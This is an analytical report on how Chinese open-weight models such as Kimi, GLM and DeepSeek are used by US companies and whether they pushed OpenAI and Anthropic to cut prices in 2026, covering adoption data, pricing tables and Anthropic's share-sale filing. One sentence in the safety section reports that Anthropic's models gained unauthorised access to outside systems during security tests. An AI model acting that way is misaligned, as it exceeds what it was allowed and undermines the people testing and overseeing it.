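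The case of Anysphere, which makes Cursor, is different because the Chinese model is inside a product it sells. On 19 March 2026 it released Composer 2 and advertised it as a frontier-level coding model without naming the underlying model. Within hours, a developer examining Cursor's API traffic found an identifier for Kimi K2.5. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, admitted that leaving this out had been "a miss". Cursor now states in its technical report that it built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5.

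According to the committees' letter, Cursor has more than a million daily users and more than 50,000 business customers. Cursor also offers American models, so not all of them use Composer 2, but those who tried it on the first day didn't know it was derived from a Chinese model. They pay Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August.

According to the letter, Cursor said Composer 2 beat leading American models on benchmarks at roughly one-tenth of the inference cost. Cursor was promoting its own product, and the figure excludes what it spent on further training. Still, the lower inference cost explains why a company whose main expense is running models would start from Kimi. Anysphere has since told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. It has made no decision and set no timetable, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run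 Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026).

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, so neither company would appear in records of payments to Alibaba or DeepSeek. Records of payments to cloud companies would include the servers but not which models ran on them.

### Sending hard work to one model and easy work to another

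DoorDash's automated code reviewer sends simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery's report on Fang's post of 6 July. On DashBench, the company's internal coding benchmark, the pair did better and cost less than the combination of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 that it replaced.

The comparison changed both models at once. Fable 5 is stronger than Opus 4.8, so Fable alone could explain the better results, and Kimi may have only lowered the cost. Anthropic lost the routine reviews but kept the hard ones, which now run on its most expensive model.

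Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, has published the Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of 1,250 legal tasks. A model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion that experts set for it. Fireworks AI ran 100 of these tasks with Harvey. In one arrangement, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 did the work and could consult Claude Opus 4.7 when unsure, which it did 0.83 times per task on average. The last column divides the cost by the number of tasks passed.

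| Configuration | Tasks passed (of 100) | Cost of the run | Cost per task passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | $954 | $68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | $560 | $51 |
| GLM-5.1 with Opus 4.7 as adviser | 18 | $368 | $20 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | $121 | $10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | $75 | $7 |
| Kimi K2.6 with further training | 15 | $84 | $6 |

With 100 tasks, the difference between 18 passes and 14 could easily be luck, but the threefold difference in cost could not. Fireworks sells access to open models and chose the test, and the costs leave out the further training, but the gap is large enough to remain even with considerable bias.

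Adding the adviser to GLM-5.1 cost $247 more and led to six more passed tasks, or about $41 for each extra pass. The adviser is worth paying for only if a firm values each additional fully correct piece of work at more than that. With this setup, Anthropic would have received at most $247, about a quarter of the $954 it would earn if Opus did everything.

There is only weak evidence for the claim that Harvey sends tasks in practice first to GLM-5.2 and then to Fable 5. The claim may have come from a Fireworks AI test of a similar pairing on Harvey's benchmark, in which GLM-5.2 did the work and Claude reviewed it. Harvey describes Tenet, its legal model built on Kimi K3, as a research preview and is still trying to bring the research into production.

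Harvey's research shows that it expects Chinese models to be useful for pulling facts from thousands of documents into a table. Harvey trained GLM-5.2 to do this and reports better answers than the strongest competing models, at about a tenth of the cost per cell.

Lawyers would have to check the work of either kind of model. When Artificial Analysis ran its own version of the benchmark in July, Fable 5 met 93.6 percent of the individual criteria and GLM-5.2 met 91.0 percent. But Fable fully passed only 14.2 percent of tasks, at about $18.90 each. If a lawyer has to correct most documents, it is hard to persuade a firm to pay for the extra 2.6 points.

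Larger users spread their work over more models. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs an AI Gateway through which customers' software can call models from many developers. Teams making 100 to 1,000 requests a month there regularly used one model on average, those making 100,000 to a million used eight, and those making more than 10 million used 35, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). This helps explain why Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of OpenRouter's customers used a single model in a month, while more than three-quarters of organisations used several in *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications. Most customers of a marketplace like OpenRouter are small, and organisations that answer a survey about building AI agents are probably heavy users.

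### Counting firms

Ramp, a corporate card and payments company, publishes statistics on its customers' AI spending. It can't see which models they run, so it counts the firms that pay model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models, including open and Chinese ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that 4.5 percent of AI-spending businesses paid such a platform in January 2026 and 5.8 percent in June. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* puts the July figure at 6.1 percent, compared with 43.5 percent of businesses paying Anthropic and 39.7 percent paying OpenAI.

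Ramp calls its measure an imperfect proxy. It would count a firm that uses a platform only to reach Claude, and it would miss a firm that does what Airbnb does but on servers from a general cloud company. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American businesses.

Some US firms buy directly from Chinese vendors. DeepSeek led Ramp's list of fastest-growing software vendors in June, and Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, said American companies were paying it and sending it their data, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek topped Ramp's trending software vendors in June 2026*. The list ranks growth relative to size, so a vendor with few customers can lead it. Kharazian doubted that the trend would last.

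The share is higher among firms that build software with AI. Vercel (2026) reports that roughly one in eight enterprise customers of its gateway ran an open-weight model in June. LangChain found that one in three AI teams on its monitoring service ran one in April, up from one in five nine months earlier. LangChain's figure includes American open models, and it may count a team that tried a model briefly the same as one that depends on it. It mostly predates DeepSeek V4, released on 24 April.

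The number of LangChain teams running open models tripled over those nine months while their share of all teams rose by only two-thirds, so the total number of teams must have grown by about 80 percent. Newer teams choose open models more often than established ones, which suggests that some of the growth in open-model use comes from firms that were not already using an American model.

The three sources are reasonably consistent, since they cover different groups of firms. Ramp counts every business that spends on AI, including those that buy only chatbot subscriptions, and open models are rare in that group. Vercel and LangChain count firms that write software around models, where open models are common.

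Senator Cotton's office repeats a much larger estimate, that nearly 80 percent of American start-ups build applications on Chinese models. That is hard to reconcile with LangChain's figure of one in three for open models from all countries, unless start-ups differ greatly from LangChain's customers. The estimate more likely describes only start-ups that had already chosen an open model.

### Tokens, spending and downloads

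Chinese models look dominant by token count. Axios reported that in mid-July the five most used models on the OpenRouter marketplace all came from Chinese companies (Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai). Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, puts Chinese open models at more than half of OpenRouter's usage. On Vercel's gateway, the share of tokens going to open-weight models from any country rose from 11 percent in April to 29 percent in June and 36 percent in July, and reached a record 62 percent on 22 August.

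The same models account for far less of the spending. Vercel reports that open-weight models made up just under 4 percent of spending on its gateway in June and nearly 9 percent in July. Anthropic had 32 percent of the gateway's tokens in June and 61 percent of the spending. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had about 12 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter and roughly half of the spending.

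The arithmetic is simple. If open models process a share t of all tokens, and their average price is a fraction r of the average closed price, their share of spending is

tr / (tr + 1 − t).

With 60 percent of tokens at a tenth of the price of closed models, open models receive only 13 percent of spending. Vercel's June figures imply that open tokens cost about a tenth as much as closed ones on average, and its July figures imply a little under a fifth. The relative price may have risen because Moonshot began selling Kimi K3 in mid-July at $15 per million output tokens.

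Token share also overstates how much work is done, because agents reread their history at every step and a weaker model often needs more steps. In July, for instance, Kimi K3's extra tokens cancelled most of its price advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol.

Neither marketplace reports how much of its traffic comes from American companies, and both handle only part of the market. Fireworks says it processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Constellation Research. *State of AI* based its study of OpenRouter on 100 trillion tokens, which Fireworks would process in about two and a half days at that rate. More than 95 percent of Fireworks' traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data, which public rankings do not capture. But Fireworks does not break down its traffic between Chinese and American models.

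The House committees claimed in their letter to Anysphere that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent at the end of 2025. The source is a post on the blogging site Medium. No organisation measures the world's AI workloads, so the figure is unreliable.

Downloads are an even weaker measure of use. The Chinese models' 41 percent share of Hugging Face downloads may include students' experiments and automated tests that fetch the same file every time they run. Airbnb could download Qwen once and use it to answer 80,000 people a day for a year, while DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated models from six developers and may have only tested some of them. Hugging Face's totals also cover the whole world, not just the US.

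Derivatives are somewhat better evidence, because someone had to do work to make them. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen in March. Constellation Research reports more than 151,000 in August, with 180 to 210 added each day. That pace would add at most about 32,000 in five months, so either the March total was well above 100,000 or the two counts used different rules. But many derivatives are compressed copies of an existing model, which take little effort to make and may have no users.

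### New work or work taken from American models

Chinese models can grow quickly without taking any customers from American companies. According to Asplund's figures, OpenRouter's token volume nearly tripled after March, while Chinese open models rose from a small fraction of the total to a little over half. The remaining volume was larger than OpenRouter's entire volume in March, so use of other models also grew, and much of the Chinese growth came from work that nobody had been sending through OpenRouter before. Some jobs are only worth doing when tokens are cheap, and they would shrink or disappear if the only available models cost ten times as much.

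Vercel's data contain a better case of substitution. In personal-assistant applications, Google lost over half of its share of tokens in a single month. DeepSeek gained most of what Google lost, and its own share more than tripled. A change that fast suggests that developers switched existing products, although a share can fall while volume holds steady. Developers could switch easily because the gateway's customers change models by changing a setting.

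Ramp's customers saved mostly by using cheaper American models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* attributes the growth in volume to models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet. Frontier models such as Opus, Fable and Sol had fallen to 45 percent of tokens from a peak of 53 percent in August, and some businesses had set company-wide defaults that steer employees away from them. Ramp found that open and Chinese models did not drive these changes. Chinese models could have lowered these firms' bills only if Anthropic or OpenAI had priced their cheaper models with Chinese competition in mind.

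## Whether US labs' prices have responded

OpenAI and Anthropic lowered several prices in the summer of 2026, within weeks of strong releases by Z.ai and Moonshot. OpenAI's largest cut, 80 percent, was to its smallest model, which a Chinese open-weight model nearly matched. Yet OpenAI had quadrupled the input price of its best model between August 2025 and April 2026, and Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier. Chinese competition is one possible explanation for the summer's cuts, but cheaper computing and rivalry among the American companies fit some of them better.

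### Price changes since January 2025

The table lists the main price changes, in dollars per million input and output tokens. The 2025 prices are those the companies published at the time. For 2026, the April increase comes from Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026), and GPT-5.6's launch prices come from the software developer Simon Willison, who quotes OpenAI's announcement of 26 June. The later entries come from the companies' own pages and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

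| Tier | Date | Model | Compared with | Earlier price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | June 2025 | OpenAI o3 | Itself | 10 / 40 | 2 / 8 |
| Flagship | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.25 / 10 | 2 / 12 |
| Flagship | November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 15 / 75 | 5 / 25 |
| Flagship | 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 2.50 / 15 | 5 / 30 |
| Flagship | 21 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Itself | 5 / 30 | 4 / 20 |
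| Flagship | By November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | 10 / 50 | 8 / 40 |
| Middle | 30 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Itself | 2.50 / 15 | 2 / 12 |
| Middle | 10 August 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Price planned for September | 3 / 15 | 2 / 10 |
| Middle | By November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 / 20 | 2 / 10 |
| Small | October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.80 / 4 | 1 / 5 |
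| Small | 30 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Itself | 1 / 6 | 0.20 / 1.20 |
| Small | By November 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 / 1.20 | 0.10 / 0.50 |

Flagship prices have not moved in a single direction. GPT-5 cost $1.25 for input and $10 for output in August 2025. Less than nine months later, GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30, four times as much for input and three times as much for output. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 one day before DeepSeek previewed V4 and kept those prices for four months. During that time, DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro by 75 percent, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and Moonshot released Kimi K3. By November, OpenAI was charging $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a new tier above Sol.

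Anthropic cut its Opus price by two-thirds in November 2025, but by mid-June 2026 it was selling a stronger model, Fable 5, at twice the new Opus price. Fable has since become cheaper to use than its list price suggests. The coding attempt priced earlier costs $4.00 on Fable 5.2 and would have cost $6.50 on Fable 5, assuming Anthropic charged its usual tenth of the input price for Fable 5's cached input. Google's most recent price change was an increase, when its half-price promotion on Gemini 4 Carbon ended on 30 November.

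Flagship prices can rise while the price of any given level of ability falls, because each new flagship can do more. OpenAI calculates that GPT-5.6 Luna matches the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6 percent of the cost per task. A buyer satisfied with last year's best model can therefore now pay far less for the same ability, while a buyer who always wants the best model has paid more.

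Large price cuts also predate the current Chinese models. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80 percent in June 2025, when the main Chinese rival was DeepSeek R1, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus when no open model matched it on difficult programming work. Large cuts by American labs are common enough that the size of the 2026 cuts alone does not show that they were a reaction to China.

### From the June complaints to the August cuts

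Customers complained about their bills before the prices moved. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), published on 2 June, reports a consultant's story of a client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of firms switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Two weeks later, Caixin's *AI巨头出现"降价潮" AI应用或向更低成本模式转变* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was considering large cuts to its token prices to counter similar cuts that Anthropic might make. Caixin also noted that some of the cheaper models customers were choosing were Chinese.

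The next ten weeks went as follows:

- 16 June: Z.ai releases GLM-5.2.
- 26 June: OpenAI announces GPT-5.6, charging as much for Sol as for GPT-5.5.
- 16 July: Moonshot announces Kimi K3 at $3 and $15, and publishes the weights on 27 July.
- 24 July: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5.
- 30 July: OpenAI cuts Luna by 80 percent and Terra by 20 percent.
- 10 August: Anthropic drops the increase it had planned for Sonnet 5.
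- 16 August: DeepSeek's higher prices take effect.
- 21 August: OpenAI cuts Sol's input price by 20 percent and its output price by a third.

OpenAI described the Sol price cut as a promotion lasting until at least 21 November, but it has since released GPT-6.2 Sol at half the promotional price. Subscription prices did not change, but OpenAI reduced the credits that Luna and Terra use, so subscribers could do more work before reaching their limits.

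Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 in June at an introductory price of $2 and $10, and planned to charge $3 and $15, the same as for Sonnet 4.6, from September. It then made the introductory price permanent, according to the changelog on its *Claude Sonnet 5* page. This decision mattered more than it seems to, because Sonnet 5 divides the same text into about 30 percent more tokens, as Willison pointed out at the launch. For a fixed amount of text, the planned price would have been a rise of about 30 percent from Sonnet 4.6. The introductory price is equivalent to $2.60 and $13 at Sonnet 4.6's token count, a fall of about 13 percent.

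Some of the price competition took the form of free tokens, which do not appear in list prices. Pylon, a customer-support company, received about $1.6 million in free tokens from one vendor, $65,000 from another and $10,000 from a third, according to ChinaTechNews. Its chief executive, Marty Kausas, did not name the vendors. One company's account is not enough to show how common such offers were, and a vendor might make them to win a customer from another American lab as readily as from a Chinese one.

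Anthropic also raised prices for some customers that summer by changing its terms. Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents, ran 1,000 agents on a top Anthropic model through a subscription that cost $200 per employee. Anthropic then stopped allowing outside agent software on its subscriptions, and Telnyx's chief executive said paying per use would cost about $100,000 a day. Telnyx moved its agents, now 1,400 of them, to Z.ai's models, but kept Anthropic's Fable for planning and OpenAI's Sol for reviewing the results. Anthropic evidently could not charge Telnyx its full price for routine work.

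### Cheaper computing, American rivals or Chinese ones

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the July cuts to engineering and does not give competition as a reason. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote low-level production code, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20 percent, and ran experiments that raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15 percent. If these gains are separate and Luna benefited as much as Sol, Luna's tokens became about 30 percent cheaper to produce (0.8 / 1.15 ≈ 0.70).

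A 30 percent cut would have lowered Luna's output price from $6 per million tokens to about $4.20, but OpenAI lowered it to $1.20. Unless OpenAI now sells Luna at a loss, a million output tokens cost it at most $1.20 after the engineering gains and roughly $1.70 before them, so the launch price was at least about three and a half times the cost. OpenAI gave up most of that mark-up within five weeks. Gains from earlier years do not change this conclusion, because OpenAI already had them when it set the launch price.

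Terra's 20 percent price cut is about the size of the saving in computing costs. In the pricing model set out earlier, a leader whose costs fall by a dollar lowers its price by only 50 cents. If OpenAI passed on the whole saving, it was probably under more pressure than the leader in that model.

Pressure from DeepSeek could have led OpenAI to cut Luna's prices. After the cut, Luna cost $0.05 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored nearly the same, cost $0.03. OpenAI cut Luna's input, cached and output prices by the same 80 percent, so the same tasks would have cost about $0.25 each before, roughly eight times as much as on V4 Flash, and few buyers who had compared the two would have paid that.

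Google also had a cheap small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, priced at $0.25 for input and $1.50 for output. Willison compared Luna's new price with those of Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's new price was exactly a fifth below Flash-Lite's on both input and output. However, Flash-Lite and the V4 models were already on sale when OpenAI set Luna's launch price, so neither rival explains the timing of the new price on its own. Use of open models did grow, with their share of tokens on Vercel's gateway more than tripling between April and July.

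Competition among US labs best explains why Anthropic cancelled its planned Sonnet 5 price increase. The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts* notes that Anthropic gave no reason and did not reply to questions. The planned prices, $3 for input and $15 for output, were 50 and 25 percent higher than Terra's. Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic reverses its planned Sonnet 5 price hike*, a vendor's blog post, attributes the decision to cuts on GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, the model from SpaceX's AI division. It wrongly says both cuts came in the same week. OpenAI had cut GPT-5.6's price eleven days earlier, which still left Anthropic time to respond. Kimi K3 cost the same as Anthropic had planned to charge, so K3's price alone gave Anthropic little reason to cancel the increase.

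The Sol cut has two plausible causes, competition from Anthropic and competition from China. Anthropic's Opus 5 cost $5 and $25, and Sol's new price was again exactly a fifth lower on both. China's Kimi K3 had come close to Sol in ability and cost $0.94 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, against Sol's $1.04. The cut would have brought Sol's cost below K3's, to between $0.69 and $0.83 depending on the mix of tokens. Outlook Business' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol prices for developers* mentions both sources of competition. DeepSeek's price increase five days earlier had, if anything, weakened the Chinese pressure, although its V4 Pro was much less capable than Sol.

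US prices also influenced Chinese prices. Moonshot charged $2 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, a third less than for K3. Anthropic had been charging the same prices for Sonnet 5 since June.

Economies of scale are another possible explanation, since more volume keeps chips busy and spreads the cost of training over more customers. Xinhua reported in August that industry observers saw OpenAI's cuts as a way of using its scale and infrastructure to squeeze competitors that rent their computing and are not yet profitable. But after an 80 percent cut, OpenAI needs to sell five times as many tokens to earn the same revenue from Luna. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent cut raises a model's share by about 7 percent, which would imply only about three times as many tokens. Their estimate is probably too low, and it comes from much smaller price differences. Even so, OpenAI must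 have expected customers to respond far more strongly than that, or been willing to lose revenue on Luna for a while.

Both companies were also preparing to go public, which gave them a reason to put customers ahead of margin for a few quarters. Meta's Muse Ember came too late to contribute to the summer cuts, but it may affect small-model prices next. In early November, Artificial Analysis called it the cheapest model to score 36 on its index.

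Chinese and other open models probably account for part of the Luna cut, which was too deep for engineering alone to explain and came on a model with a near-equal open rival. Their part in the Sol cut is less certain, and there is little sign that they influenced the Sonnet 5 decision. It is therefore too simple to attribute the price war to customers switching to cheap Chinese models, as Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) did and as Liu (2026) largely did in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*.

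### Revenue, margins and the share sale

Anthropic made its accounts public on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a share sale. They show that its sales grew quickly throughout the period when cheap Chinese models were spreading.

| Quarter | Revenue | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $0.38 billion | Negative |
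| First quarter of 2026 | about $4.7 billion | −13% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 19% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | 11% |

The revenue figures come from Parekh (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, except for the first quarter of 2026, which is the half-year total minus the second quarter. The margins up to the second quarter of 2026 come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, and the third-quarter margin comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The adjusted margin excludes pay in shares and non-cash charitable gifts. The half-year net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor guide to how the business performed, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for notes whose value rose with Anthropic's.

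Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio could have fallen because Anthropic was able to charge well above its costs, because its models became cheaper to run, or because its training costs grew much more slowly than its sales. Second-quarter revenue rose 1,368 percent from a year earlier and computing costs rose 300 percent, which is consistent with all three explanations.

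Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* treats Anthropic's number of large customers as a sign of pricing power. The number spending more than $1 million a year rose from 500 in February to more than 1,000 by early April. But a company can sell more to large customers without being able to raise its prices, and the count predates both DeepSeek V4 and the summer's price cuts.

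The third quarter is more informative because it includes the cuts. Revenue rose by $5.2 billion, but adjusted operating profit fell from about $2.2 billion to about $1.8 billion. Cheaper models and free credits would lower profit, but so would higher training costs. Revenue growth slowed to 45 percent, from more than 100 percent in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, attributes the slowdown to OpenAI's impressive Astra, customers' dislike of several Opus versions, Fable's data-retention terms and perhaps a quiet season. He does not list Chinese models as a cause. In early September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had updated Fable partly to answer complaints about its cost.

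The way customers buy Claude may also protect Anthropic's prices. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan. In July none of the three offered the leading Chinese open-weight models on its main AI platform, according to ChinaTechNews, so a firm that buys Claude through its existing cloud contract would have needed a new supplier to switch to one of them. Anthropic is more exposed to its five largest customers, which provide about a quarter of its revenue and could bargain hard or move work in bulk.

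Less is known about OpenAI. Xinhua reports that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from business related to OpenAI in its 2026 financial year, about 70 percent of its AI revenue. In December, Fortune reported that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was said to be stagnating. Price cuts could cause that, since revenue falls at first when each token sells for less, but so could losing customers to Anthropic.

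Investors do not appear to expect Chinese models to destroy the labs' profits. Anthropic went public at $83 a share on 19 November and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. On 4 December the shares stood about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune, after falling below it in the first week. That valuation depends on years of growth and healthy margins, but it may also reflect some chance that Washington restricts Chinese models. Investors had been much more nervous in July, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value after Kimi K3's announcement.

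Anthropic's IPO prospectus runs to more than 300 pages, 94 of them on risks. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (Kitson, 2026) identifies the main threats as rivals that are catching up, collapsing prices and rising bills. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises Anthropic's warning about distillation, in which others could copy its models through systematic queries. This would make Claude less distinctive and let competitors launch similar products at lower cost. Mowshowitz also reports Anthropic's view that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves AI that improves itself. That view suggests Anthropic is not confident that customers would stay with its present models at present prices.

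### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Margins on individual models would be the most useful evidence of why a price fell. In the earlier pricing model, the leader's price falls by 50 cents if its own cost falls by a dollar or if the quality gap shrinks by a dollar. Its profit per task rises by 50 cents in the first case and falls by 50 cents in the second. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish margins for each model, and Anthropic's company-wide margin combines the tokens it sells with the models it is training.

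Another approach is to compare prices for work where open models are close competitors with prices for work where they are not. OpenAI's July price cuts allow a crude version of this. The company cut Luna's price by 80 percent and Terra's by 20 percent, and left Sol's unchanged. If engineering savings were similar for all three, something other than cost must explain the difference. However, Luna also had the most rivals, both Chinese and non-Chinese, so the comparison suggests that competition mattered but can't show whether Chinese models were responsible. With only three models and one date, the pattern could also be chance.

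A better comparison is hard to make because a lab charges the same token price for translating a menu and for finding a software flaw. Liu reports that Chinese models took the largest share of OpenRouter spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. If labs could price by category, the discounts should be largest in those seven. Confidential contracts might have a similar pattern of discounts, since a customer that mostly does translation can more credibly threaten to leave than one that mostly does security research.

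Buyers who cannot use Chinese models would make an even better control group. If a defence contractor and an ordinary software company spend the same amount on Claude for similar work, and the software company gets a bigger discount, the most likely reason is that it can credibly switch to Kimi or GLM. If both get the same discount, competition from Anthropic's American rivals is probably setting the price. Procurement firms that see many contracts could make this comparison, but none appears to have published one.

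Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November, so its effect on American prices can be compared with that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download. A single month of prices will provide little evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic release new models so often that nearly every Chinese launch falls close to an American one.

### Safety warnings and commercial interest

The labs' public statements about cheaper rivals have mostly been about value. An OpenAI spokeswoman said in July that the company had trained GPT-5.6 Sol to use far fewer tokens, and an Anthropic executive said customers could choose between intelligence and price among Anthropic's own models, ChinaTechNews reported. Neither said that Chinese models had forced a price cut. Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, expects OpenAI to use Anthropic's published margins as a guide to how far it can undercut.

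Anthropic has also warned that copies made by distillation may lack its safety controls and create national security risks. Critics see a commercial motive in such warnings, because restricting Chinese models would remove the labs' cheapest competitors. On TechCrunch's podcast, Kirsten Korosec asked whether a ban would help Americans win the AI race or merely ensure that "certain frontier labs do better than others". The article in ChinaTechNews, originally from The Next Web, argued more bluntly that the dispute over restrictions was really about prices.

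Anthropic's prospectus gives the critics some support. It warns that strict AI rules in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places develop and sell products faster. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that Anthropic will not slow its own development unless the whole industry does. Anthropic therefore has a direct interest in rules that also bind its Chinese competitors, whatever it believes about the danger. American competitors of the Chinese developers also gave evidence to the House investigation.

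OpenAI and Anthropic respond that they support open-weight models. In July, OpenAI signed an open letter that 235 companies had signed, though only after the original signatories. The letter argues that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them weakens competition and creates single points of failure. Willison saw it as an attempt to prevent US restrictions on open weights, and thought concern about such restrictions was reasonable after the government's treatment of Fable 5.

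That episode is also the best evidence that the warnings are not purely commercial. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both models for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions. A company that persuades officials that advanced models are dangerous risks having its own products restricted first. Anthropic also told investors that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, and that 5 to 7 percent of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. As a public benefit corporation, it is legally required to weigh responsible AI development against its shareholders' financial interests.

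Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic plays down the dangers of AI to investors. Critics could take that as proof that the warnings vary with the audience. It fits less well with the idea that the warnings are a sales pitch, since the share sale would have been the obvious place to make that pitch. The labs' motives are probably mixed, but whether a particular warning is true has to be judged mainly by testing the models.

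## Whether cheap Chinese open-weight releases will continue

American companies release stronger models every few months, so today's Chinese models will hold down American prices less each year unless newer ones replace them. Chinese developers could stop releasing open-weight models because they lose too much money or decide to keep their best models closed. The Chinese government could also forbid publication, and developers could lose access to the chips and American model outputs they train with.

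### Losses, state money and price rises

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China concluded in November 2026 that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses, with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. They see this as a deliberate strategy to sell cheaply until foreign firms depend on Chinese models, then charge more. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote of combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

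The losses are easy to believe. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, roughly a month's subscription and API income multiplied by twelve, passed $100 million in early March, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Anthropic's revenue that quarter was about 190 times as large. Moonshot has grown since, but sales on that scale could hardly have paid to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

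Chinese developers' prices can cover the chips and electricity that run a model without covering the cost of training the next one. The prices of independent hosts are the best available evidence of running costs. Doubleword charges less than Z.ai for GLM-5.2, so Z.ai's price probably covers its running costs, unless Doubleword is selling at a loss. DeepSeek's summer price for V4 Pro was far below WaveSpeed's and may not have covered running costs. Since August, DeepSeek's price for output at peak hours has been slightly above what WaveSpeed charged in June, so it probably now covers them.

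Z.ai has raised its prices too. It charged $2.20 per million output tokens for its flagship GLM-4.7 at the end of 2025 and twice that for GLM-5.1 by May 2026. Higher Chinese prices raise the limit on American prices a little (in the pricing model set out earlier, by 50 cents for each dollar increase), but they also make it more likely that Chinese developers can afford to keep releasing open-weight models.

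The weak point in the House committees' theory is that a company that sells below cost to win a market has to be able to raise prices afterwards, and published weights make that hard. If Z.ai tripled its price for GLM-5.2, its customers could move to another host running the same model. A developer can recover its losses only on a new model that it keeps closed or publishes under a restrictive licence, so licence changes are a better sign of the strategy than price changes.

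Investors are meanwhile paying for training. In October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing, which would be one of the largest private rounds for any AI company (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). Two weeks later the reported sum was $15 billion, from Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). With that much cash DeepSeek could publish several generations of models without making a profit, though its investors will eventually want a return.

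Alibaba can also pay for Qwen through its cloud business. According to Xinhua, the cloud division had revenue of 41.6 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, up 38 percent from a year earlier, and AI products brought in 9 billion yuan. A free model can be worth its cost if it draws customers to Alibaba's servers. New companies are also still starting to build models. Osawa, in *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, compares the latest three entrants, all from other parts of the technology industry, to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash each building a language model from scratch. A shortage of money would probably reduce the number of Chinese developers long before it ended open releases.

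### Flagships that stay closed

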